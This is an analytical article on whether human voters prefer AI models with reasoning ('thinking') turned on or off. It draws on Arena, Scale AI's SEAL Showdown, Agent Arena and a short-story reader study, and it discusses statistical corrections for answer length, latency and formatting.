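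Even the April comparison does not fully isolate the effect of thinking. According to Lin, Alibaba built the hybrid by first training a reasoning model, then adding the direct mode in a stage called "thinking mode fusion". Each mode could learn a different writing style from its own examples, so switching modes may change the answer's style as well as the reasoning behind it. Lin warns that a poorly merged model can behave like "two awkwardly stitched personalities".

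This kind of training seems to matter, because hybr models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were rated about the same with thinking on or off. In the same November table, DeepSeek-V3.1 was rated 1417 ± 6 with thinking off and 1416 ± 7 with it on. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the ratings were 1425 ± 3 and 1423 ± 4. If voters disliked long reasoning in itself, DeepSeek's thinking modes should also have been rated clearly lower. More likely, Alibaba's training made its thinking models' final answers slightly less appealing, though differences in waiting time could also have contributed.

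Outsiders can't check this from Alibaba's disclosures. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford centre that studies large AI models, gave the company zero for disclosing which data from its own users goes into training. But the weights of both July models are public, so researchers could test the explanation. They could have Instruct-2507 rewrite Thinking-2507's final answers in its own style without changing the content, then ask people to vote between the originals and the rewrites. If the rewrites won by about as much as Instruct-2507 does on Arena, style would account for most of the gap.

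## Claude with thinking on and off in Scale AI's chat comparisons

Alibaba's hybrid model may have learned a different writing style for each mode, so it is useful to check another developer's models that also use the same weights with thinking on and off. In September 2025, the data company Scale AI launched a preference arena, SEAL Showdown, which rated three Claude models in both modes. All three were rated higher with thinking off, by 26 to 42 points. But for two of them, the gap in rank appeared only after Scale corrected for answer length and loading time.

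### How Showdown collects votes

Showdown's comparisons take place during ordinary chats in an app run by Scale, where people use models from many developers for their own work. The app occasionally offers to show two answers to the user's latest message. One comes from the model the user was already talking to, and the other from an opponent that Scale's software selects. Both answers stream side by side without model names. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad", then sees the names, and the chat continues from the winner. Users can decline a comparison, but only before they see the answers.

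The voters are contributors to Outlier, Scale's platform for people who help produce AI training data (Gu, 2025, *Introducing SEAL Showdown*). They aren't paid to vote, but they get free access to models that can cost hundreds of dollars a month (Bloomberg, 2025, *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*). Some of them have probably graded model answers for a living, so they may judge differently from the general public.

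According to Scale AI's technical report, the median user is 31 and 89% have at least some college education. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Around 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer.

The prompts are mostly conversational, such as open questions, small talk and requests for writing. Coding makes up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%, so only about one prompt in six is the kind that reasoning benchmarks test. Scale also had a language model grade the difficulty of each prompt from 1 to 5. Most prompts scored 3 or lower, meaning someone with a college education could answer them. Level 4 calls for an advanced degree, and level 5 includes problems from mathematical olympiads.

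Scale has a commercial interest in this subject. It sells evaluation services and data for training and testing models, though it does not sell data to Chinese labs, according to Fenkell (2026), in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*. A finding that benchmarks miss what users want makes human preference data look more valuable. Meta is a customer and owns a 49% non-voting stake, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Showdown also rates a Meta model, Llama 4 Maverick, but it came second to last of 13 entries, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism. Scale does not share the votes behind its rankings, so outsiders cannot recalculate the rankings with different corrections.

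### Three Claude models, each in two modes

Scale entered each Claude model twice, once with thinking and once without. The table shows the ratings on 20 September 2025, with Scale's confidence intervals.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Lead with thinking off | Expected win rate with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1093.6 (+9.0/−6.9) | 1067.2 (+7.9/−9.7) | 26.4 | 53.8% |
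| Claude Opus 4 | 1065.8 (+5.9/−7.5) | 1039.3 (+6.3/−7.0) | 26.5 | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1075.0 (+6.4/−4.7) | 1032.9 (+5.4/−5.6) | 42.1 | 56.0% |

The two intervals do not overlap for any of the three models, so the leads are unlikely to be due to chance. The leads are also large compared with the differences between Claude versions. Opus 4.1 with thinking had almost the same rating as Opus 4, its predecessor, without thinking.

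However, these ratings are adjusted from the raw votes. Scale's rating model controls for length, Markdown formatting and loading time, as well as any advantage of the model that the user was already talking to. The win rates in the table therefore estimate how often each model would win if both answers matched in length, formatting and loading time. Answers from a thinking model usually take longer, so the actual votes between the two modes may have been much closer.

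### Hard prompts and easy prompts

Scale also grouped direct battles between the two modes of a Claude model by prompt difficulty. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts (levels 4 and 5), but thinking made little difference on easier ones. Thinking models similarly gain on expert prompts in Arena's data. Scale concluded that difficult prompts were too rare for this advantage to affect the overall ranking.

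Ordinary prompts dilute this advantage, just as they dilute a gain in benchmark accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the thinking version wins 60% of votes on the hardest tenth of prompts and 50% on the rest. It then wins 51% overall and leads by about 7 rating points, which is less than the margin of error in any of the three Claude comparisons. If three tenths of prompts were hard, it would win 53% and lead by 21 points.

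The lead is also so small that it would disappear if the thinking version won 48.9% of votes on the easier prompts instead of 50%. If voters slightly disliked its style across many of these prompts, that could cancel a clear advantage on the difficult ones.

The prompt mix can explain why thinking gained so little, but not easily why the thinking versions ended up 26 points or more behind. If a thinking version won the same 60% of votes on the hardest tenth of prompts, it would have to win only about 45% on the rest to end up 26 points behind. Scale's direct battles show no such weakness on easier prompts. The corrections are a more likely source of most of the deficit, at least for the two Opus models.

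### What each correction changes

Scale published each model's rank before any correction, after each correction alone, and after all of them together. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. Two models with different ratings can therefore share a rank.

| Model | No correction | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
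|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, thinking off | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Opus 4.1, thinking on | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4, thinking off | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Opus 4, thinking on | 6 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Sonnet 4, thinking off | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Sonnet 4, thinking on | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Before any correction, the two modes of Opus 4.1 shared second place and the two modes of Opus 4 shared sixth. After correcting for loading time, Opus 4.1 dropped to fourth without thinking and seventh with it, and Opus 4 dropped to seventh without thinking and ninth with it.

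Sonnet 4 is different because its thinking version already ranked two places below the non-thinking version before the corrections, which then widened the gap. Two places in a ranking of 13 is weak evidence of a real difference, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole result to the corrections.

Correcting for length alone also separated both Opus pairs, which suggests that the thinking versions wrote longer answers. Voters tend to prefer longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The most verbose models lost the most from the correction. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

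The effects of length and loading time are hard to separate, because longer answers take longer to finish. When Scale corrects for only one, it also removes part of the effect of the other, so the separate columns cannot show how many places the thinking versions dropped because of each factor.

Markdown, the simple symbols that a chat app turns into headings, lists and bold text, had little to do with the Opus results. Correcting for it left both Opus pairs tied. It mattered much more for OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which often returned plain text through the company's API. Scale didn't ask them to format their output, and both models ranked low.

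Correcting for Markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth and raised o4-mini's score, but not its rank. Correcting for length and loading time as well returned o3 to ninth. Readers comparing o3 with a well-formatted chat model in the uncorrected ranking could easily have blamed o3's reasoning for a deficit that came partly from missing formatting.

### Should a rating correct for delay?

Scale found that answers with longer loading times won more votes, after controlling for length and formatting. When loading time has a positive weight in the rating model, slow models get lower strength estimates because some of their wins are attributed to loading time.

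Suppose a thinking version takes 20 seconds longer to answer, and the rating model counts each extra second as a one-point advantage (both numbers are invented). If voters choose the thinking and non-thinking versions equally often, the rating model attributes 20 points of the thinking version's success to the wait and rates it 20 points lower than the non-thinking version.

The reason for this correction is that people may reward the wait itself. Scale suggested that users unconsciously take delay as a sign of a more thorough answer, even though they don't enjoy it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, with 240 people who used GPT-4o for writing and advice tasks. Each person waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before every answer began. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness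 at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds.

The same model produced all of these answers, so the delay caused the difference. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Delay had no significant effect on trust. If Showdown's voters reacted the same way, uncorrected ratings would be higher for thinking models because they seemed thoughtful, regardless of what they wrote.

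The case against correcting for loading time is that thinking causes the delay, so a regression may not be able to separate the effect of the wait from any improvement thinking makes to the answer. Scale's rating model gives every model its own strength, so the weight for loading time comes from variation within each pairing, when one model takes longer than it usually does against that opponent. A model that is always slow does not by itself produce a positive weight.

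A thinking model probably takes longest on hard prompts, where Scale found that thinking helps. If so, the thinking version would win more often when it was slower because its answers had a larger advantage, not because voters were impressed by the wait. The regression would still attribute part of that advantage to loading time and subtract it from the model's rating. Scale acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the link between slowness and votes.

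Chen and colleagues found that congestion delays won no detectable extra votes, which supports this objection. Congestion has little to do with a prompt's difficulty, so it tests the effect of waiting more cleanly than Scale's regression does. But compar:IA shows neither answer until both have begun, whereas Tan and colleagues varied the wait before the first word. Showdown measures the full loading time, so neither study settles what Showdown's voters responded to.

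The right choice also depends on what the rating is for. Chen and colleagues point out that delay distorts a leaderboard meant to measure the quality of the text, but belongs in the score if the leaderboard measures the service people receive. In that case, the score should also include the effects of waiting that votes don't always reflect. Each doubling of the wait for the first answers reduced the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%.

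Delay can have the opposite effect in other arenas. In Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, programmers compare models inside a coding tool and can vote for the answer that finishes first if it is good enough. Among 40,000 votes from one week, GPT-5.2 did better at low reasoning effort than at medium, and Gemini 3 Pro did better at low than at high. Cognition attributes such results to speed. It also ranks its own fast model on this leaderboard, but that model isn't part of the comparisons between effort levels. These comparisons cover coding tasks rather than ordinary chat, but they show that reactions to delay differ between arenas, so no single correction would work for all of them.

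The ratings without a loading-time correction better reflect which Claude mode people prefer in an app, because anyone who turns thinking on also gets the delay. To find out which mode writes better text, Scale could hold both answers until they are complete and then stream them at the same pace. This would remove the difference in delay, so Scale wouldn't need a regression to estimate its effect on the ratings.

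### Later Claude models and GPT-5

Scale AI added more Claude models in a November 2025 follow-up post, *SEAL Showdown*. The post reported ranks with and without the style corrections for five pairs of models that share the same weights.

| Model | No corrections: thinking off | No corrections: thinking on | Corrected: thinking off | Corrected: thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
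| Opus 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

With the corrections, all five models ranked lower with thinking than without it. Without the corrections, the two modes of Sonnet 4.5 tied for first place, Haiku 4.5 ranked one place higher with thinking, and the three older models ranked two or three places lower with it. Those three include both Opus models, whose two modes had tied in September. Voters may have slightly preferred the older models' direct answers, but the corrections make that preference look larger and more consistent.

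Scale also tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, using the same weights. After the corrections, it ranked 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. Scale wrote that this decline also appeared without the corrections, but the uncorrected ranks were 18th at both low and medium effort and 20th at high. Much of the apparent decline with extra reasoning again depends on the corrections. On Arena, whose published style features don't include a correction for loading time, GPT-5.4 later did slightly better at high effort than at its default setting.

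More effort did not help GPT-5 with coding prompts either. It ranked eighth at low effort, 16th at medium and 18th at high. Scale cautions that coding questions in a chat app may differ from the long programming tasks OpenAI optimised the model for.

Scale also asked people to write prompts to compare GPT-5 with other models. Leaving out ties, GPT-5 won 26% of its battles against Opus 4.1 without thinking and 31% against Opus 4.1 with thinking. It won 35% against Opus 4 in both modes, and against Sonnet 4 it won 35% without thinking and 34% with thinking. With about 80 battles per opponent, the margin of error on each figure is around 10 percentage points, so the differences are too small to show that either Claude mode was stronger.

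As of late May 2026, Scale Labs, the company's research site, listed the newer Claude Opus 4.7 at 1063.09 with thinking and 1062.23 without, based on about 6,100 and 5,400 votes respectively. A difference of less than one point is a tie, so turning thinking on does not always produce the deficits seen in September 2025.

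## Claude on Arena: everyday prompts, expert prompts and agent tasks

Arena voters rate Claude models slightly higher with thinking on, but in Scale AI's Showdown, three of the same models scored lower with thinking on. For Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the lead on Arena is under 10 rating points and isn't clearly larger on coding or difficult prompts. More reasoning can make a much larger difference when Claude works as an agent on long tasks.

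### Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7

IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's leaderboards from a Chinese technology site, gives these ratings for 6 to 12 July 2026.

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Lead with thinking | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 1504 ± 4 | 1498 ± 4 | 6 ± 6 | 50.9% |
| Opus 4.7 | 1503 ± 4 | 1494 ± 4 | 9 ± 6 | 51.3% |

Both ratings in a pair are uncertain, so the margin of error on the lead is the square root of 4² + 4², or 5.7 points. The 9-point lead is clearly larger than that, but the 6-point lead is only just larger. Because Arena rounds its ratings to whole points, the unrounded 6-point lead could be above or below the margin. In 1,000 votes between the two versions of Opus 4.7, the thinking version would win about 513.

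IT之家 treats the top five models as tied because their scores are within 30 points of each other. That threshold is too wide for models with 46,000 to 63,000 votes each.

The thinking versions' lead has held up as votes have accumulated. In March, when each version of Opus 4.6 had about 12,000 votes, CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard listed them at 1502 and 1501, a tie. By 18 November, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 7 points higher with thinking. The November figures include most of the July votes, so they don't independently confirm the lead, but the larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation.

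Benchmark scores for these two pairs are harder to compare. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko lists Opus 4.7 at 57.28 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with thinking at maximum effort, but measuring what thinking adds also requires a score with thinking off. Other same-weights pairs give a rough idea of how large the gain is likely to be. GPT-5.5 scored about 10 points higher in coding at high effort than without reasoning, and thinking raised the AIME score of Alibaba's April hybrid by 57 points. If Claude's benchmark gains are similar, very little of that improvement shows up in its Arena rating.

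One likely reason is that Claude, like other thinking models, doesn't always think much. In its announcement of Opus 4.8, Anthropic said that Claude thinks "more frequently and more deeply" at higher effort settings, which implies that it sometimes answers without thinking. When it does, the two versions are about equally likely to win the vote.

### Eight Claude pairs

Matching the rows of Arena's table of 18 November 2026 to Arena's named ranking of 22 November gives eight Claude pairs.

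| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Lead with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 1494 ± 4 | 7 ± 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 1496 ± 3 | 7 ± 4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1474 ± 4 | 1470 ± 3 | 4 ± 5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1456 ± 3 | 1455 ± 3 | 1 ± 4 |
| Opus 4.1 | 1450 ± 3 | 1448 ± 3 | 2 ± 4 |
| Opus 4 | 1426 ± 4 | 1414 ± 4 | 12 ± 6 |
| Sonnet 4 | 1402 ± 4 | 1391 ± 4 | 11 ± 6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 1388 ± 4 | 1373 ± 4 | 15 ± 6 |

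No Claude model in the table has a lower rating with thinking on. The thinking versions lead by about 7 points on average, with a margin of about ±2, so the advantage is almost certainly real. But it is tiny, because a 7-point lead means winning 51% of votes.

The three oldest models gain the most from thinking. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gain more than the three models released just before them, though only by a few points. This doesn't quite fit the idea that newer models gain less because reasoning training has already improved their direct answers. The amount of thinking also varies. The names of several older entries include a thinking budget of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, while the newest ones include an effort level instead.

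These results conflict with Showdown's, where Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 all had clearly lower ratings with thinking on. Scale's corrections probably explain much of the difference, but they don't explain Sonnet 4's result, because it ranked lower with thinking even without the corrections. Differences between Scale's and Arena's voters, or the prompts they wrote, may also have contributed.

Style control doesn't seem to reduce the measured preference for thinking. Without it, the two versions of Opus 4.6 appear to have Arena ratings of 1501 ± 3 and 1497 ± 3, judging by their vote counts. That is a lead of about 4 points, compared with 7 points with style control.

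### Coding and hard prompts

If ordinary prompts dilute the benefit of thinking, the lead should grow on prompts where reasoning matters more. Arena's coding category is an obvious place to look. In July, IT之家 listed these ratings there:

- Opus 4.7: 1553 with thinking, 1550 without
- Opus 4.6: 1550 with thinking, 1547 without
- Opus 4.8: 1537 with thinking, 1533 without

The leads are 3 or 4 points, no larger than on all prompts. With about 7,000 to 17,000 votes per entry, the margins on these leads are between ±8 and ±11, so a true lead could be 10 points but not 30.

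The leads on Arena's hard prompts, which make up about a third of the total, are almost identical to those on all prompts. In the rows of Arena's autumn table that best fit the two pairs, Opus 4.6 has ratings of 1535 and 1529, a lead of 6 points, and Opus 4.7 has 1528 and 1520, a lead of 8. These rows were matched to the models by price and vote counts, so they are less certain than the named ratings.

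Dilution alone doesn't easily explain this result, because thinking should then give these Claude models a visible advantage in a category full of code, even if the advantage vanishes in the overall rating. Perhaps Claude without thinking already answers most of these coding questions well enough, or writes out its reasoning in the visible answer. Voters may also not notice when one piece of code is more correct than another.

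### Expert prompts

In November 2025, Arena introduced a stricter category called expert prompts. It selects them by the depth of reasoning they require and how specific they are, and only 5.5% of all prompts qualify.

A month later, Arena compared ratings on these prompts with ratings on all prompts for 42 thinking models and 97 non-thinking models. It applied style control and left out models rated below 1300. A model's expert advantage is its rating on expert prompts minus its rating on all prompts. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 without thinking was rated 1545 on expert prompts and 1460 on all prompts, an advantage of +85.

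The median expert advantage was +15 for thinking models and −9 for the others. Arena called this "a clear advantage" for thinking, but noted that the thinking label alone doesn't guarantee that experts will prefer a model. Opus 4.5, for example, had the largest expert advantage of any model when run without thinking, but only about +52 with thinking.

### Why the two medians mislead

The two groups also differ in age. No developer sold a thinking model before late 2024, so every older model in the study is in the non-thinking group. Newer models generally do better on expert prompts whether they think or not, so the age difference alone would create a gap between the groups' medians.

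OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini had expert advantages between +14 and +35, while its GPT-4 family was between −13 and −39. Most of the first group reason before answering, but they are also newer and were trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of thinking. Age seems to matter among thinking models too. The early thinking model o1-preview scored −11, and both versions of DeepSeek's R1 scored slightly below zero.

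The mix of developers has a similar effect. Google had the widest gap between the two groups, with its thinking models averaging +16 and its other models −29. But Google's non-thinking group includes the open-weight Gemma models, which scored between −33 and −70. Gemma models aren't versions of Gemini with thinking switched off, so their low scores don't show how thinking affects Gemini.

An example with invented numbers shows that differences in model age alone can produce a large gap. Suppose every new model has an expert advantage of +20, every old one has −15, and thinking has no effect. If 90% of thinking models are new, they average +16.5. If 40% of the other models are new, they average −1. Thinking models then lead by 17.5 points.

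Anthropic's models come close to a real example. Its thinking models averaged +35 and its other models +16, but in the Opus 4.5 pair, the non-thinking version scored more than 30 points higher. The non-thinking average is low partly because it includes Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5, which have no thinking versions and scored between −5 and −15.

### Matched pairs on expert prompts

Comparing two versions of one model removes most of these differences, because both versions have the same developer and are about the same age. But the pairs in Arena's study give conflicting results.

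**Opus 4.5** gained about 33 points more without thinking, but Arena had added it to the leaderboard on 26 November, only five days before the date of the data. If each version had 5,000 votes by then, only about 275 would have been on expert prompts. The margin of error would be about ±40 points on each expert rating and almost ±60 on the difference between them, so chance could easily have produced the result.

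xAI's Grok 4.1 shows the opposite pattern. Its non-thinking version had an expert advantage of −25, while the average for the Grok 4.1 family was −8. If the family has only these two versions, the thinking version must have scored about +9, or 34 points more. The thinking version also has a small lead across all prompts, with a score of 1472 against 1461 on CodeSOTA in March.

The results for **Qwen3-235B** probably favor the thinking version too. Its expert advantage was +64, the highest of any Chinese model. Instruct-2507 was 22 points ahead on all prompts in November 2026, so it would need an expert advantage of at least +42 to match Thinking-2507 on expert prompts. Arena put the average expert advantages for Alibaba's Qwen3 and earlier QwQ reasoning models at only +20 to +25. If Instruct-2507 was close to that range, Thinking-2507 overtook it on expert prompts. This is the study's clearest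 sign that a preference for the instruct version can reverse on harder questions. However, Thinking-2507 has received fewer than 9,000 votes in total, which implies fewer than 500 on expert prompts and a margin of error of about ±30 points.

The thinking version rated higher in two pairs and lower in one, all with wide margins of error, so these results do not establish a general rule. Scale AI's direct battles also favoured Claude's thinking versions on difficult prompts, which makes some advantage plausible, but the 24-point gap between the medians is a poor estimate of its size. The models now have many more votes, so Arena could make a better estimate possible by publishing expert ratings and margins of error for every pair.

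### How Agent Arena scores long tasks

In text votes, people usually judge one or a few answers that they can read in a minute or two. On 4 June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard, Agent Arena, for work that takes longer.

A user in Agent Mode asks for a finished piece of work, such as a website or a research report. Arena picks a model at random to run the session and doesn't reveal its name. This model, called the orchestrator, decides when to search the web, write files or run programs from the bash command line. The user sees only one agent, so they can't vote between two answers.

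Arena (2026) instead scored each session on five signals at launch:

- Confirmed success: whether the user's final click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove".
- Praise versus complaint: whether the user's messages praised the work more often than they complained about it.
- Steerability: whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it.
- Bash recovery: how many more commands the agent needed after one of its own commands failed, with a penalty for giving up.
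- Tool hallucination: whether the agent tried to call a tool that does not exist.

The last signal also catches reasoning text that leaks into the space for a tool's name, an error that thinking can introduce.

For each signal, Arena estimates a model's effect as a difference between two averages:

effect of model m = average outcome in sessions run by m − average outcome if every model ran an equal share of sessions

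Arena gives recent sessions more weight, then averages the effects over all the signals and calls the result net improvement. A score of +8% means a model does about 8 percentage points better than the average model. Random assignment makes the comparison fair. If users chose their own models, people with the hardest tasks might pick the strongest ones and lower those models' scores.

Agent tasks involve much more work than ordinary chat. Arena counted 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% involved writing code and another 8.9% debugging it. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and in about a third of sessions the model's input was at least 128,000 tokens by the final turn. A small mistake early in such a session can spoil everything that follows, so checking a step before acting on it should help more than it does in a short chat.

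### Thinking and effort on the agent board

Arena's agent board of 13 August 2026 has one Claude pair with thinking on and off, and two other models at several effort levels.

| Model and setting | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, thinking off | +7.66% | $0.69 |
| Opus 4.7, high effort | +8.17% | $1.15 |
| GPT-5.5, default | +6.35% | $0.43 |
| GPT-5.5, high effort | +7.73% | $0.74 |
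| GPT-5.5, xhigh effort | +8.90% | $0.97 |
| Opus 5, high effort | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| Opus 5, max effort | +11.95% | $3.31 |

Thinking added only half a percentage point for Opus 4.7, while the cost per task rose by two thirds. The thinking version had joined the board five weeks earlier, and a difference this small may well be chance. GPT-5.5 shows a steadier gain of about 2.5 points from its default setting to xhigh. Raising Opus 5 above high effort nearly doubled its cost but brought no gain.

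Opus 4.8 may have benefited more from thinking. Arena added both versions to the board on 9 June. In August, the thinking version was sixth, at +9.78%. The version without thinking was not among the top-16 models that Arena listed with prices, the lowest of which scored +6.19%. If it was still on the board but outside the top 16, it trailed the thinking version by at least 3.59 points, several times the difference for Opus 4.7.

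Reasoning effort made a larger difference for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. On Arena's autumn board, it scored −4.80% at low effort, −1.04% at medium and +2.86% at max. Extra reasoning moved it from clearly below average to slightly above, for a few cents more per task.

Scores from August and November aren't directly comparable because Arena changed two of the signals in between. Since 30 September, Arena's steerability signal has credited models for needing fewer corrections as well as for responding well to them. Since 12 October, its bash signal has counted failures per command. Arena's help page of 18 November lists four signals in the index, and tool hallucination is no longer one of them. A score can also fall when a strong new model joins and raises the average.

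### Effort labels in November 2026

By November, the shift to effort labels had left few clean comparisons between versions of the newest models with and without thinking. On 22 November, 13 of the top 15 entries on Arena's text leaderboard had an effort label. The other two were Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 without thinking, in 13th and 14th place. None of the newer models in the top 15, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, had a version without thinking there.

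The effect of extra reasoning effort on ratings depends on the type of task. In the week to 2 August, IT之家 reported that Opus 5 scored 1492 ± 6 on text at high effort and 1490 ± 9 at max, a tie. On the leaderboard for front-end web development, where people vote on working web pages, the same model scored 1669 ± 11 at high effort and 1705 ± 15 at max. That 36-point lead means max effort would win about 55% of votes against high effort. Voters rewarded extra reasoning when they could see its effect in a page that worked or looked better.

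The differences are larger still in agent sessions that involve coding. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) gives these figures for 22 November:

| Model | Effort | Index | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 1487 | $33.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 1380 | $8.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 1315 | $4.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Max | 1329 | $8.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 1244 | $1.55 |
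| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | 1241 | $2.13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1232 | $0.80 |

Max effort added 65 points for Opus 5.5 and 85 for Sonnet 5.5, but only 9 for GPT-6.1 Sol, even though Sol's baseline was medium effort. The index resembles an Elo rating, but Arena builds it from session signals, so these points don't convert to win rates in the usual way. Users also wait longer at max effort, where Opus 5.5 took about 26 minutes on the median task, compared with 9 minutes at high.

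Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, led the Coding Index by 107 points. It also led the overall agent board, where IT之家 reported a net improvement of 27.44% (± 3.0), compared with 19.12% for second-place Opus 5.5.

Fable 5.2 had no such lead on text. Arena rated it at 1502 and the much older Opus 4.6 with thinking at 1503, while IT之家's copy from the same week had both at 1503. Opus 4.6 without thinking was only 6 points behind Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had just over 5,000 text votes and a margin of ±9, so it could still prove several points better than Opus 4.6, but not 107 points better.

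Fable 5.2 is a different model from Opus 4.6 and also runs at a higher effort setting, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. It does show that a large improvement in long, tool-based work can leave a model's chat rating almost unchanged. The same could be true of improvements from thinking, so a near-tie on text is weak evidence that thinking adds little on other tasks.

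## Short stories judged by readers and by language models

Arena's creative writing ratings have wide margins of error, and delay and formatting may influence its voters. A small controlled experiment with short stories removed most of those influences. Its seven readers showed no clear overall preference for thinking models, but an LLM judge scoring the same stories favoured the thinking model almost every time.

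### How the experiment worked

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a November paper by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and elsewhere, compares stories that two models wrote from the same premise. The researchers took 15 premises from a Reddit forum for writing prompts and five from Reedsy, a platform for writers. One of them reads, in full, "Hide something from your reader until the very end." For each of the 20 premises, they generated three pairs of stories, each about 500 words long:

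- DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3
- GPT-5 at its default reasoning effort against GPT-4o
- GPT-5 at high effort against GPT-4o

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 are the thinking models. R1 shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-5 probably differs from GPT-4o in data and architecture as well as reasoning training. The DeepSeek pair is therefore the better test of reasoning training, although R1's training also changed its writing style. No pair compares one model with thinking on and off.

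Seven undergraduates studying English or psychology read all 60 pairs side by side without knowing which model had written which story. For each pair, they chose the better story on five qualities from the Psychological Depth Scale, a 2024 rating scheme for fiction: authenticity, empathy, engagement, how strongly it provoked emotion, and narrative complexity. They also chose an overall favourite and could not declare a tie. They saw only the finished stories, so neither the wait nor the reasoning text could affect their choices.

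### What the readers preferred

The table shows the share of votes for the thinking model, with 95% intervals. Each figure comes from 140 votes, and an asterisk marks an interval that excludes 50%.

| Quality | R1 over V3 | GPT-5 (default) over GPT-4o | GPT-5 (high) over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 47.9% [33.5, 61.8] | 55.7% [36.6, 75.9] | 52.1% [28.4, 75.2] |
| Provoking emotion | 61.4% [51.2, 71.6]* | 70.7% [58.4, 83.3]* | 62.9% [46.2, 79.7] |
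| Empathy | 52.9% [35.2, 71.2] | 68.6% [56.2, 84.1]* | 69.3% [57.7, 84.4]* |
| Engagement | 39.3% [22.0, 54.9] | 58.6% [47.2, 70.2] | 65.0% [50.1, 80.7]* |
| Narrative complexity | 58.6% [47.2, 71.3] | 55.0% [38.7, 72.1] | 52.9% [33.1, 73.5] |
| Overall preference | 42.9% [27.4, 57.5] | 60.0% [43.4, 77.5] | 62.9% [45.7, 80.8] |

Overall, readers leaned towards GPT-5 and away from R1, but all three intervals include 50%, so none of these preferences is statistically clear.

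The thinking models did best on emotion. Readers favoured GPT-5 on empathy at both effort settings, even though many users had complained that it seemed colder than GPT-4o. They also found R1's stories more moving than V3's. About one of the 18 intervals would exclude 50% by chance if readers had no preferences, so GPT-5's narrow result on engagement deserves little weight.

R1's stories may have lost votes because they were less engaging, although that interval also includes 50%. One reader complained that an R1 story "takes too long to reach the prompt".

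GPT-5's share of the overall vote rose by only 2.9 percentage points when it reasoned more. It used about 7,800 reasoning tokens per story at its default setting, around ten times the length of the story, and about 11,600 at high effort. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more between two sets of pairs, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning helped.

### What seven readers can establish

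For a single set of 20 pairs, the smallest lead the study could reliably detect was 63% of votes to 37%. On Arena's scale, that is about 92 rating points, far more than the 7 to 30 points that separate most thinking and instruct versions there. The interval for R1 runs from about 170 rating points behind V3 to about 50 ahead. The experiment therefore can't confirm or contradict the small gaps on Arena.

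The September version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reported a clear preference for GPT-5. It gave the same percentages as the November version, but its intervals were about half as wide, at 52.6% to 69.5% for default effort and 55.9% to 72.7% for high effort. Intervals that narrow are about what you would get if 140 different people had each voted once. But seven people cast 20 votes each, so one reader with a strong preference can shift the total. The wider November intervals account for this better. These seven readers chose GPT-5 more often, but a different group of seven might not.

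*HEART* (2026), a larger study of emotional support, found a similar result for GPT-5. People and LLM judges compared short replies to someone describing a painful situation. GPT-5 scored 116 rating points higher than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 92 points higher than GPT-4o. However, the researchers disabled chain-of-thought reasoning, so the ranking doesn't measure the effect of thinking before replying. The paper is also unclear about how much of the ranking comes from human votes, and Hippocratic AI, the company behind the study, ranked its own model second.

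### Taste or chance?

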